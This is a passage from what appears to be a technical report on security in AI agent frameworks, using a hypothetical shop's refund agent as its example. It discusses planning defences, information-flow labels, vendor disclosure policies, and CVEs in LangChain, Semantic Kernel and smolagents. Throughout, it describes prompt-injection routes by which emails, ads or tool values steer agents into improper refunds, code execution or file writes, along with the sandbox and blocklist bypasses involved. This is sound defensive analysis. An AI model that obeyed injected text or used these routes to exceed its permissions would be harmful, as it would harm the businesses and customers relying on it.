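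Fixed plans are even harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare in advance for likely situations, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The researchers also showed that an attacker could steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner.

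Writing the plan in advance also lets code check it before anything happens. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, translates the program into a finite set of states and tests every path through them against rules about the order of steps. The shop could, for example, require an ownership check before any refund. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because its translation treats loops cautiously. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more sceptical about checking Python programs in advance, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to tell where information flows.

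### What the guarantee covers

If the labels and policies are right, FIDES provides two guarantees that no detector offers: untrusted text can't trigger an action reserved for trusted prompts, and content can't flow directly to anyone outside its set of permitted readers. Both hold even if the model follows injected instructions, because ordinary code decides whether to allow each action.

The word "directly" matters because an outsider may learn something from which calls the agent makes, even if no secret text leaves the shop. For example, if the agent replied only to people with an open order, a reply would reveal that the order exists. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly all outside communication once the agent had read anything secret.

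CaMeL's interpreter has a related gap. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that a variable can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value. The paper also advises reviewers to look closely at the places where a system deliberately relaxes its guarantee. In FIDES and PRUDENTIA, these include the exception for short answers and the endorsements.

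The guarantee also assumes that the user, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the tools' code are trustworthy. Most of the attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested were in tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A flaw in the framework that let an outsider run code could remove the labels' protection altogether.

The assumption about users is the most troublesome one for the shop. Costa and colleagues normally label the user's messages as trusted. If the shop offered its agent in a chat window, the user would be the customer, and a typed demand for a refund would count as trusted unless the developer changed the label. Microsoft's own general safety guidance for Agent Framework classes user messages as untrusted.

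Labels don't replace authorization either. A model with an entirely trusted prompt can still mix up two order numbers, and the policy would let the refund through, so the ownership check inside `issue_refund` remains necessary.

### Labels that spread too far

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so over a long run the policy tends to end up blocking most useful actions. Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated it without a language model. They generated thousands of abstract tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divided the calls among several agents and made some of the calls introduce a secret label. Any agent that received the label kept it. They then measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

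The label spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no intermediary picked it up. Across nine ways of connecting five agents, the correlation between the density of direct links and the measured loss was −0.96. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more links mean more connections to monitor, and no arrangement eliminated the problem. The simulation can't measure how many real tasks would fail, because a policy would not necessarily block a call made under a secret label.

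The shop already has a simple form of this isolation. Its server starts a new run for each message, so one customer's text doesn't restrict how the agent handles the next message. A personal assistant that works through a whole inbox in a single conversation would have a much bigger problem, because text from one email could restrict how it handles the rest.

Designers disagree about how to loosen labels safely. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the framework shortens the conversation. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents need declassification, a controlled way to make a confidentiality label less strict. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether a secret may be released depends on the situation. They prefer to ask a person about each call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that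 estimate how much of the original information an output carries. These labels would block less, but the policy would depend on an estimate.

### Labels that are wrong

Finer labels reduce the spread but are easier to get wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026) discusses this trade-off for an agent's memory. Giving every note from a session the session's most restrictive label is safe, but it makes the notes nearly useless. Labelling each note separately is more practical, but the system must then identify each note's sources, and an attacker can write text that makes those sources harder to identify. *AgentKernel* uses separate labels despite this risk and adds a separate limit on what the agent can execute.

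Code can also choose labels during a run. *APPA* (2026) lets registered functions label sources whose labels aren't set in advance. If a function returns a label that is too permissive, a call can pass a check it should have failed, although preset ceilings limit the error.

Even careful labels involve guesses. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. If the shop did this with customer mail, an injection the detector missed would count as trusted text, and the refund policy would no longer stop it.

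## What the frameworks assume and leave to the developer

If an injected instruction in an email makes the shop's agent refund the wrong order, the framework's maintainers may argue that fixing the agent isn't their job. They could classify the incident as a vulnerability, meaning a fault in their own code that they will repair and announce, as an accepted risk, meaning behaviour they know about and have decided to leave alone, or as a mistake by the shop's developer. The classification depends on what the maintainers have promised that the framework will do, so the facts of the incident often aren't enough to decide it. The maintainers can also change that promise.

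### What LangChain counts as a flaw

LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use any credential in any way its permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, it is safest to assume the model may delete data. By this rule, the shop should plan for the possibility that its agent refunds every payment the card-processor key lets it access. Most of the precautions LangChain suggests restrict the agent, for example with read-only credentials, access to only one directory or a few tables, or a container around it. It recommends using several together, because fine-tuning and good design make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out.

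LangChain takes reports of flaws in its open-source code through Intigriti, a platform for security researchers. LangChain is most interested in faults that affect a project's default behaviour or commonly used configurations, attacks on its build and release process, and leaked keys. It excludes prompt injection unless the injection is a way of exploiting a vulnerability in the framework's code. It also excludes faults in the developer's own code, faults that appear only in non-default configurations, and faults in templates and examples. Applied to the shop, the rules would probably work out like this:

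| What happens | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| `issue_refund` doesn't check who placed the order, and a customer collects someone else's refund | Developer's mistake |
| An email persuades the model to request an improper refund, and the framework runs the call | Accepted risk |
| The developer turns off a protection that is on by default, and an attacker gets in | Developer's mistake |
| Text in an email makes LangChain's own code run a program on the server | Vulnerability |

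The refund that the model was persuaded to request is the debatable case. The framework runs it without asking anyone because automatic invocation is the default, and LangChain most wants reports about default behaviour. But LangChain also considers it expected behaviour to run developer-supplied code "as designed", and the refund function is the developer's code. The default can therefore be dangerous for the shop without being a flaw in LangChain.

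By early December 2026, the programme had received 190 submissions and accepted 25, or 13%. That percentage doesn't measure how many reports described real problems, because LangChain doesn't publish how many of the others were duplicates, out of scope, unproven or still waiting for a decision. The programme pays no bounties, although its statistics include $13,250 in payouts, presumably from an earlier arrangement.

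The rules on prompt injection seem to have become stricter during the year. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, listed "prompt injection without demonstrated exploitability" among the reports the company would usually reject. Read literally, this left room for a report showing that an email could make an agent pay out money. By December, the researcher also had to show a fault in the framework's code. Practice may have changed less than the wording, because the February policy already excluded problems that affected LangChain's users without a vulnerability under LangChain's control.

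The February policy also left out `langchain-experimental`, a package for research code. Before using LangChain in its own production systems, Microsoft (2025) had its security team review it, and the team found several problems in `langchain-experimental` and in `langchain-community`, which holds third-party integrations. Both packages are optional, but Microsoft warned that customers might use them without knowing how they differ from the core. LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, described separating them from the core as the first step in making LangChain ready for large companies. The separation protects developers who install only the core, but those who import a function from the experimental package may not realize that the maintainers make fewer promises about it.

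### The threat models proposed in 2026

A threat model lists a system's parts, its trust boundaries and the attacks its makers expect, and can record who is responsible for stopping each attack. Kennedy (2026), a member of LangChain's GitHub organization, drafted one in March for Deep Agents, a LangChain library whose agents can edit files, run shell commands and delegate to other agents. The draft put prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool calls out of scope. Kennedy wrote that the project's responsibility ended at providing human approval, because the project could stop a dangerous action from running but couldn't stop a model from requesting it.

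One reviewer asked why this was out of scope, given how many other components it could affect. Kennedy answered that LangChain doesn't restrict which models developers use, so it can't guarantee how those models behave. This is a good reason not to promise that a model will resist an attack. But the approval step should work with any model, so the freedom to choose a model is not much of a reason to promise less about that step.

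Other comments showed that the maintainers didn't fully agree on what their code protected. The draft listed several protections for shell commands, including an approval step that is on by default. A reviewer asked whether the mitigation existed in only one component and not in the library or the command-line tool. The draft also counted a setting that confines file paths as a security control, but a reviewer replied that it "wasn't really done for security purposes". If a researcher had found a way to bypass that setting, LangChain would first have had to decide whether it was a security control at all.

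In April, Kennedy (2026) proposed two more threat models, one for LangChain's core package and one for its main agent package. AI agents wrote them, and Kennedy reported validating the findings against the source code. One finding was that the optional shell tool passes on the model's commands without validating them. The document classes this as intended because a separate execution policy is supposed to isolate the commands. Another finding was that the "edit" decision in human review can change a call's tool name and arguments, and the server doesn't check them against a schema. The shop would therefore have to control who can submit a reviewer's decision. Otherwise, an outsider could turn a pending $40 refund into some other call.

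LangChain adopted the practice at least in part. Kennedy's April proposal was still open in mid-April, but by December the disclosure programme told researchers that "some repositories" include a `THREAT_MODEL.md` file with the project's trust boundaries and accepted risks. It is unclear whether the April documents are among them, because the programme doesn't name the repositories and Kennedy had given neither file that name.

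### Microsoft's "shared responsibility"

Microsoft calls building secure agents "a shared responsibility between Agent Framework and application developers". The framework supplies the building blocks, and developers have to validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure the tools for their situation. Developers also choose the software that connects to outside services, and Agent Framework doesn't manage authentication, encryption or connection details for those services.

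The developer also has to decide which add-ons and saved sessions to trust. Add-ons that supply chat history or background information can insert messages with any role, including the system role, which has the most influence on the model. Microsoft therefore advises developers to attach only add-ons they trust. It also compares restoring a saved session from an untrusted source to accepting untrusted input. Someone who tampered with the shop's stored conversations could turn a customer's old message into a system instruction.

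Agent Framework doesn't limit the length of inputs and outputs or the rate of requests because, Microsoft says, the framework "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's bills, suggests that developers often don't set such limits either. It examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen MCP server projects and found a verified safeguard in 17. Only one project limited cost. The audit covered tool servers, not Agent Framework applications. It also didn't count limits that exist only in deployment settings, so the share of projects with safeguards is probably somewhat higher.

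Developers carry far more of the shared responsibility for safety than Microsoft does, though Microsoft does choose some cautious defaults. Text without a stated role enters the conversation as a user message rather than a system message, and full conversations are not logged unless a developer turns that on. Neither default interferes with a working agent. Requiring approval for every tool would interrupt nearly all agents, and Microsoft leaves that choice to the developer.

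### A code executor that is "not a security sandbox"

Hugging Face's framework, smolagents, is built around agents that act by writing Python code. Its local executor runs that code on the developer's machine and restricts which modules and built-in functions the code can use. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that this executor "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor, such as a Docker container or a cloud service.

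In an older version of its documentation, Hugging Face described the local executor more hopefully, as "a first layer of security" rebuilt from the ground up to be safer than the ordinary Python interpreter. Even then it warned that no solution would be completely safe, and it gave the same warning about local execution, in capital letters, in a smolagents release announcement.

In 2025, an escape from this executor received a CVE number. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes it as a sandbox escape in version 1.14.0 that allowed remote code execution and undermined "the core security boundary intended to isolate untrusted code". Under the current wording, there is no such boundary, so someone who reported a similar escape today could expect to be told that the executor was never meant to contain hostile code.

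Public bug reports from the summer of 2025 suggest that the classification was already uncertain. On huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* page, a report about remote code execution through the Python tool is marked "not applicable", one about unsafe loading of stored objects is marked "informative", and several others are marked as duplicates. The labels don't come with reasons, so some of the reports may have been wrong.

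The newer wording is more accurate, and a developer who reads it will be safer, but it doesn't protect one who runs the shop's monthly refund calculations in the local executor without reading it.

A missing warning can also count as a vulnerability. In July 2026, the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database published *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), an advisory with a severity score of 7.1 about the code library for LangSmith, LangChain's commercial platform. Developers could download prompts published by strangers, and these could contain settings that changed how an application ran, including the address to which it sent its model requests. Prompts could carry such settings by design, according to OSV. Part of the flaw was that the library didn't distinguish a stranger's prompt from one belonging to the developer's own organization, or warn about the difference.

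### Whether a general library could do more

Maintainers have a good argument for leaving authorization to developers, because a general library has no information about what a particular application should allow. A $900 refund would be absurd for a shop that sells $40 lamps but routine for one that sells sofas, and LangChain's code receives the same function name and number in both cases. A rule strict enough for the lamp shop would break the sofa shop's agent, while a looser one would give the lamp shop false confidence. The maintainers also can't promise that a model will ignore injected text, since they neither train it nor choose it. OpenClaw divides responsibility in nearly the same way as LangChain and rejects reports that show a prompt injection but no way past a boundary.

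Mellafe Zuvic, a critic of the frameworks, proposes a remedy that still depends on the developer's knowledge. ScopeGate runs between the model and the tools and blocks any call its policy doesn't allow. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the approved list. But a person has to write that list and set the limits on amounts. Mellafe Zuvic classifies the gap in the frameworks as a documented design choice and doesn't claim a CVE for it.

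Still, ScopeGate shows that a framework can provide the gate without knowing what a shop sells, and keep it shut until the developer fills in the policy. The gate is also easy to get wrong, which is a reason to write it once and share it. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount of NaN ("not a number") because the comparison with the maximum didn't catch it. A shop writing its own check in an afternoon could easily make the same mistake and never test for it.

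The argument from generality is weaker for libraries with a narrower purpose. Mellafe Zuvic also examined Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Its developers know that it moves money and which fields hold the amount and the customer. The public code restricts which actions an agent may use, and the Stripe key can restrict them further. Within those limits, the code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Stripe's servers may apply checks that the audit didn't cover.

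The main argument against the present division of responsibility is that most developers keep the defaults. If so, a risk that the maintainers have accepted becomes a risk for thousands of applications whose developers never considered it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers, supports this for server settings. It found that unauthenticated exposure mostly came from a few lines that were the easiest option in current templates and frameworks. Since LangChain excludes templates and examples from its disclosure programme, developers could copy such a line from one of them without it ever counting as a LangChain vulnerability.

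### The comparison with database libraries

Database libraries address a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input. Willison (2025) argued that these queries give complete protection when developers apply them correctly, and that fixing a mistake restores it. He was objecting to the claim that, because no security fix is perfect, a 99% effective defence against prompt injection is good enough.

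The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already at the core of many websites. A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults, and the flaws are now rare. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

This history supports the maintainers on one point, since database libraries also left the application to decide who may read which data, as LangChain does. A library can parameterize a query to protect the structure of a command without knowing what the application is for. But the query will still return Ben's address to Alice if the developer forgot to check whose order she requested.

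The history of SQL injection supports the critics' argument about defaults. Developers had always been able to clean up visitors' input by hand, but many didn't. Parameterized queries helped because they took about as little work as the unsafe method. In agent frameworks, the unsafe method still takes less work. A developer can expose `issue_refund` in a few lines, but adding an ownership check, an approval step and storage for the paused run takes extra work.

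The comparison fails for prompt injection, because no framework default can give a model a separate channel for data. It works better for tool calls, which ordinary code handles. For example, having the shop's code supply the order number resembles using a parameterized query. A framework could also refuse to register any tool until the developer attached an authorization function. Some developers would attach one that approves every call, but a code reviewer could see that and object, while a missing check is easy to overlook.

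### How developers configure their agents

Evidence from real configurations only partly supports the claim that developers leave the frameworks' defaults unchanged. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands on the host machine. Of those, 137 had some approval or authorization control, 103 some form of sandbox, and 98 permission rules.

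Those figures are high, but they include any project that has a control somewhere in it. A password on a local API and a confirmation prompt both count as authorization controls. In 123 of the 157 projects, Dai and colleagues also found a possible way to reach an action that is checked in interactive use through another mode, such as an automatic one. They present these as places that need review, not as confirmed flaws.

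Ordinary software tests were included in 137 projects and security-related tests in 95, but only 8 had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. So most teams add a control, but very few test whether an attacker can get past it. These are popular projects, largely coding agents and personal assistants, and a small company's private refund agent may well have fewer controls.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined the settings that developers share for coding agents. Among 2,660 assembled setups on GitHub, 2.5% gave the agent broad permission to execute commands, and 3.8% pre-approved tools broadly for a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions. A more common problem was an outside tool server with no fixed version, which appeared in 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of those that configured outside tool servers. Without a fixed version,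 the code behind a tool can change after someone has reviewed it.

Coding agents such as Claude Code ordinarily asked before running commands, and few of these repositories overrode that with broad permissions, which fits the view that defaults matter. The low rate doesn't show how people use the agents, though, because personal settings and approvals given during a session don't appear in a shared repository. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that even systems that start by denying everything become more open as approvals accumulate, and that users often forget what they have relaxed. A strict default delays this drift and means that someone has to choose to loosen the settings in the first place, but someone still has to go back and tighten them.

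Developers can also scan for mistakes automatically. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running them. It looks for tools that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations, exposed passwords and keys, and tool servers with excessive permissions. The researchers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, some reproduced from published CVEs in LangChain and others modelled on patterns in production code. It found 40 of the flaws and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively, with no false alarms. The published counts for Bandit add up to only 37 flaws, however, rather than 42.

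This was a test of a scanner, so it does not estimate how many deployed agents contain such flaws. Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the test set, which tends to inflate a tool's results. Scanners can perform much worse on ordinary code. In the MCP server survey, a pattern scanner's raw output overstated the prevalence of command injection by a factor of six.

In the shop's code, a scanner of this kind could detect a `look_up_order` function that passes its argument to a code interpreter, because that pattern is recognizable within a single function. It could miss a longer path to the same interpreter, because it doesn't follow data from one function to another. It would also be unlikely to detect that `issue_refund` never checks whether the customer is the buyer, since the code looks normal and only someone who knows the shop's rules could tell that the check is missing.

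## Flaws in which model output reached privileged code

If the shop's `look_up_order` function passes its argument to a code interpreter, the mistake is in the shop's own code, but agent frameworks have shipped the same kind of mistake in theirs. The frameworks treated the model's output as safe and passed it to more powerful code, such as an interpreter, a function that writes files, or a loader that creates program objects. Anyone who could influence the model's output, for instance by emailing the shop, could then influence that code too.

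OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, calls the general problem "Improper Output Handling". According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, in the newsletter morphic (2026), the category covers systems that pass on model output without enough validation, and OWASP specifically warns about functions that execute text as code.

These flaws give an attacker an ability that the developer never meant the agent to have, whereas a customer who tricks the agent into refunding the wrong order misuses a function that works as intended. The flaws are therefore faults in the framework even under LangChain's disclosure rules, which exclude prompt injection on its own.

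### Generated code in early LangChain

Early versions of LangChain included components that answered mathematical questions by having the model write Python and then running it. This made sense because models of the time wrote code for calculations more reliably than they did the arithmetic themselves. The components ran the code inside the application, with all of the application's permissions, so anyone who could get the model to write a different program could run that program on the server.

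Two CVEs from 2023 describe this flaw. CVE-2023-29374, published in April, concerns `LLMMathChain`, which handled arithmetic. CVE-2023-36258, published in July, concerns `PALChain`, which solved word problems by writing short programs.

LangChain could fix `LLMMathChain` properly because arithmetic doesn't require a programming language. It replaced the Python interpreter with a library that only evaluates numerical expressions. `PALChain` was harder to fix because its purpose was to run programs. LangChain added checks on the generated code and moved the component to `langchain-experimental`, a research package that comes with fewer guarantees from the maintainers. The checks were incomplete, and a bypass was assigned CVE-2023-44467 later that year.

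Developers who used `PALChain` knew that it ran code. The flaws published since late 2025 are less obvious because they were in features that seemed unrelated to running code.

### A search value that Semantic Kernel ran as code

The Python version of Semantic Kernel includes an in-memory vector store, which holds records and finds the ones closest in meaning to a query. Suppose the shop's chat window uses it for product search, through a function called `search_lamps` that takes a colour. When a customer asks for a brass lamp, the model calls the function with the value "brass". The framework first narrows the catalogue to brass lamps and then ranks them.

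Microsoft described the flaw in the first step, CVE-2026-26030, in a research post on 7 May 2026. The framework inserted the model's value into a line of Python and evaluated the line without keeping the value separate from the code around it, so a suitably written "colour" became part of the program. A developer reviewing `search_lamps` would have seen a harmless text parameter, because the evaluation took place inside the framework.

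The framework's developers had anticipated the danger and added three protections. The code accepted only a single small function, searched it for names on a list of dangerous operations, and ran it without Python's built-in functions. Malicious code could still fit inside such a function, the list omitted several names that led to the same operations, and ordinary Python objects offered ways to reach those operations without the built-in functions. Microsoft considers such blocklists fragile in Python because the language is so flexible that a developer can rarely list every way of doing something.

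An attack could work only if the attacker had some way to influence the agent's input and the agent used the search plugin with this store and its default filter. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent that met both conditions, and with a single prompt they started a program of their choosing on the computer running the agent.

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw. The filter now accepts only listed kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and only listed functions. The only variable it can refer to is the record under examination. A fourth protection is still a blocklist, of attribute names. The blocklist alone would have been a poor repair, but the allowlists greatly reduce what can reach it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to the code change under a description that mentions only the blocklist. For anyone who couldn't upgrade, the advisory's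 workaround was to avoid the in-memory store in production.

MITRE's CVE record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), is dated 19 February, so the fix was public well before the research post. On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) also listed the flaw in its security update guide. It described the risk as applying to applications that let users submit filter strings, and didn't mention a model. The shop's customers never submit a filter string, so its developer could reasonably have concluded from that entry that upgrading wasn't urgent. The May post showed that a customer could get the model to submit the value for them.

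### A file transfer that undid a sandbox

Semantic Kernel's other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, became public slightly earlier, on 6 February. It affected the `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which lets an agent run Python in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. The shop might use it to let the agent add up a month's refunds, because the generated program couldn't affect the shop's server.

The agent may still need to move files across that boundary, for example to send a spreadsheet into the container and bring a chart back, so the plugin has helper functions that run on the server and copy files in either direction. These were meant to be called by the developer's code, but in the .NET version someone at Microsoft had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool. Semantic Kernel therefore described it to the model along with the plugin's real tools, and the description included the parameter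 that sets where on the server to save the file.

Nothing checked that location, so an injected instruction could save an attacker's file anywhere the agent's process could write, including places from which the operating system starts programs automatically. The container's isolation worked as intended, but the framework itself copied the file out. The upload helper had a similar fault in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path, so an injected instruction could copy passwords or keys from the server into the container.

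The shop's developer would have made the agent vulnerable through the ordinary step of loading the plugin, because Semantic Kernel by default sends the model every function in a loaded plugin. A developer who had listed the functions the agent needed by name would probably have left out the file helpers, which would have protected the agent even before anyone discovered the mistake.

Microsoft removed the mark in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, so the model no longer receives the function. When developers call the function from their own code, the new version works out the real location of the requested path and checks that it is in a permitted directory. Microsoft added similar, optional protections for uploads.

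For those who couldn't upgrade, the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), suggested a function invocation filter that checks the file path against an allowlist. The shop could use the same hook to block refunds. A developer's check in the framework can therefore guard against a flaw in the framework itself, though few developers would have written a filter for a function they didn't know the model could call.

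Users had to read the advisory carefully to tell whether they were affected, because its text lists the repaired package as `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core`, while its machine-readable part lists `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core`. The machine-readable part also includes the Python package, with 1.39.3 as the first safe version, but Microsoft's May post identifies only users of the .NET version as vulnerable to this CVE.

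The published severity scores also differ. MITRE's official record for the file flaw, *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), gives 10, while *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 9.9. For the search flaw, MITRE again gives 10, while GitLab and Microsoft give 9.9. A CVSS score is calculated from a set of ratings, such as how much access the attacker needs beforehand. MITRE lists the same ratings as the other sources, and the standard formula gives 9.9 for them, so its 10 is probably rounded.

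One of those ratings assumes that the attacker already has a low-level account, which matters more to the shop than the missing tenth of a point. Microsoft's entry on the search flaw repeats this assumption in one answer, but in another it describes an attack "without needing to sign in". If the shop let anonymous visitors use its chat window, the formula would give 10.

### Data that LangChain rebuilt as trusted objects

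CVE-2025-68664 was a serialization flaw in `langchain-core`, which every LangChain application uses. Serialization turns a program's objects into text so the program can store or send them and rebuild them later. An agent may serialize data when it saves a conversation, caches an answer or streams its progress to another part of the application.

LangChain's serialized objects carry a reserved marker. When the loader finds the marker, it builds an object instead of reading plain data. Ordinary data could also contain the marker, either by chance or because an attacker put it there. The functions that serialize data, `dumps` and `dumpd`, should have escaped such data by wrapping it so that the loader would read it as plain data, but they didn't. On loading, LangChain therefore rebuilt the attacker's data as if LangChain had created it.

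A model's response contains fields for extra arguments and metadata as well as the visible answer. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), identifies these fields as the most common route of attack. An injected instruction could influence their contents, which the application would later save and load during normal work. A developer who never loaded a file from a stranger could still be exposed, because the dangerous text came from the developer's own application.

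The loader built only classes from approved packages, which limited the damage. But by default, it also fetched secrets from the server's environment variables, where applications commonly keep passwords and keys, so an attacker could have LangChain read them. Cyata (2025), the security firm whose researcher Yarden Porat found the flaw, also found an approved class that contacted the network as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could use that class to receive a secret without seeing the agent's replies.

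Code execution was less certain. One approved class handles prompt templates, and one of the formats it accepts can run Python when the application fills in the template. Cyata didn't find a way to trigger that by loading alone, so the application would have had to use the rebuilt template afterwards. In Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, recorded after Cyata had become part of Check Point, Cyata co-founder Shahar Tal described what appears to be the same flaw simply as remote code execution. Cyata's written report is the better guide. The official severity score of 9.3 fits it, because the score is based on a serious loss of secrets but only limited power to change anything.

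Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain acknowledged it the next day. Cyata gives the publication date as 24 December, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives it as 23 December. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report; its earlier bounties had been at most $125. Porat thinks the flaw remained in such a popular library for two and a half years because it consisted of missing code. Researchers looking for this kind of problem usually examine the function that loads data, but the missing step was in the function that writes it.

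The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including conversation history, some caches and the older of two versions of event streaming. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, one for each of the two release lines then in use. The OSV record lists only 0.3.81 as the fixed version and no 1.x version as affected. A company that relied on that record alone could wrongly conclude that version 1.2.4 was safe.

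LangChain added the missing escape and changed three defaults in the loader. The loader now builds only objects on a narrower allowlist, no longer reads secrets from environment variables, and blocks the template format that can run code. Developers can override each default, and some have to because their applications load their own classes. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

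Microsoft Agent Framework had a comparable problem. According to morphic, which draws on reporting by The Register, text injected by one user could be saved in a session and run on the server when another user returned to an earlier point in that session. Microsoft hardened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty, but issued no CVE because the framework wasn't yet generally available.

### What the repairs have in common

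The repairs came from different teams and deal with different bugs, but they follow a few common principles.

| Flaw | What the model's output could affect | Why it was dangerous | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | A calculation | LangChain ran it as Python | A library that evaluates only numerical expressions |
| CVE-2026-26030 | A search value | Semantic Kernel evaluated it as part of a line of Python | Allowlists of expressions and functions |
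| CVE-2026-25592 | The location of a saved file | Semantic Kernel wrote there without checking | Function hidden from the model, path checked against permitted directories |
| CVE-2025-68664 | Extra fields in a response | LangChain could rebuild them as objects | Marker escaped, narrower allowlist, safer defaults |

Allowlists fail more safely than blocklists. A dangerous operation left off a blocklist is available to attackers, and probably nobody notices the omission, whereas leaving a harmless operation off an allowlist stops a search from working, and someone complains. `PALChain` and Semantic Kernel's search filter both relied on blocklists that had gaps.

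An allowlist still has to be narrow. LangChain's loader had one before the flaw became public, but it covered whole packages, presumably so that developers could easily save and load many kinds of object. Most of the approved classes did nothing harmful when LangChain created objects from them, but a single harmful class was enough for an attack.

If an agent can do without a function, hiding it from the model removes more risk than checking its arguments. After Microsoft removed the mark that exposed the download helper to the model, an injected instruction could no longer trigger the helper with any path. Microsoft also added a path check, because a developer's own code might still pass the helper a path supplied by a user.

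The download function runs that check immediately before the write. A filter at a hook can make the same check, as the workaround shows, but a developer can forget to attach the filter or call the function by a route that bypasses it. Checking just before the action also leaves less time for the checked facts to change, as they did in the file-link experiment by Lazer and colleagues.

None of these repairs required a better model or a way to recognize injected text. Tal said that most of the problems he and Porat reported across several frameworks were simple to fix, often because the code just lacked a check. That is encouraging, since prompt injection itself has no complete fix. But a check works only where developers can specify exactly what valid input looks like, as they can for a colour or a file path. For a feature like `PALChain`, nearly any program is valid input, so the remaining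 option is to run the program in an isolated environment and control what enters and leaves it.

### Microsoft's case that the model is "not a security boundary"

Microsoft concluded from its two flaws that a language model is "not a security boundary". A security boundary, such as the login page of the shop's website, is a line that software is supposed to stop people from crossing without permission, so a way across it counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft means that developers shouldn't count on the model to keep a stranger's text away from the tools. As in its guidance for Agent Framework, Microsoft wants them to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as hostile, and to assume that an attacker can do whatever the exposed tools allow. Microsoft (2026) repeated the rule about parameters in June, in the next post of the same series.

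This is sound advice on how to write tools. The model that suggests a colour for `search_lamps` has no information about how the framework will use the word. Even with an honest customer and a well-behaved model, the value might contain a character that breaks the line of Python. Training the model to resist injections wouldn't fix that, but handling the value correctly fixes it for every model the shop might use.

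Microsoft goes further and argues that the model "isn't the issue" because it is "behaving exactly as designed". This is true in the narrow sense that the model is designed to turn language into tool calls. But developers also train current models to ignore instructions planted in documents and to refuse obviously harmful requests. A model that passes along an attacker's code as a colour has failed to behave as trained, even if the framework should have been ready for that failure.

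The research post treats the model's behaviour as affecting the outcome. It recommends looking for malicious intent at the model level as well as suspicious activity on the server, and it includes a practice exercise in which the player must get past the agent's "natural language defenses" to reach the faulty code. Microsoft demonstrated the search flaw with a model running locally and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work on a leading model. In an earlier post about the LangChain flaw, Microsoft had said that the attention to prompt-level protection was justified but that this protection covers only one layer of risk.

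Tal reaches a similar practical conclusion for a slightly different reason. He expects that very few of the agent failures reported this year will be caused by the model, partly because models' own defences have become fairly reliable. He still tells companies to assume that an injection will succeed and plan for it. Tal's employer sells security products, but companies can follow his advice without buying one.

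A developer can also wrongly conclude from the slogan that the framework must be the boundary instead. In all of these cases the protection failed in the framework, even though Semantic Kernel's filter had three safeguards and its code plugin had a real sandbox. By recommending that developers monitor the server for unexpected programs, Microsoft acknowledges that the framework may fail again.

Validating arguments as hostile input keeps the model's output from becoming code or reaching the wrong file, but it doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, so the shop still needs its ownership check.

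### Whether attackers have used these flaws

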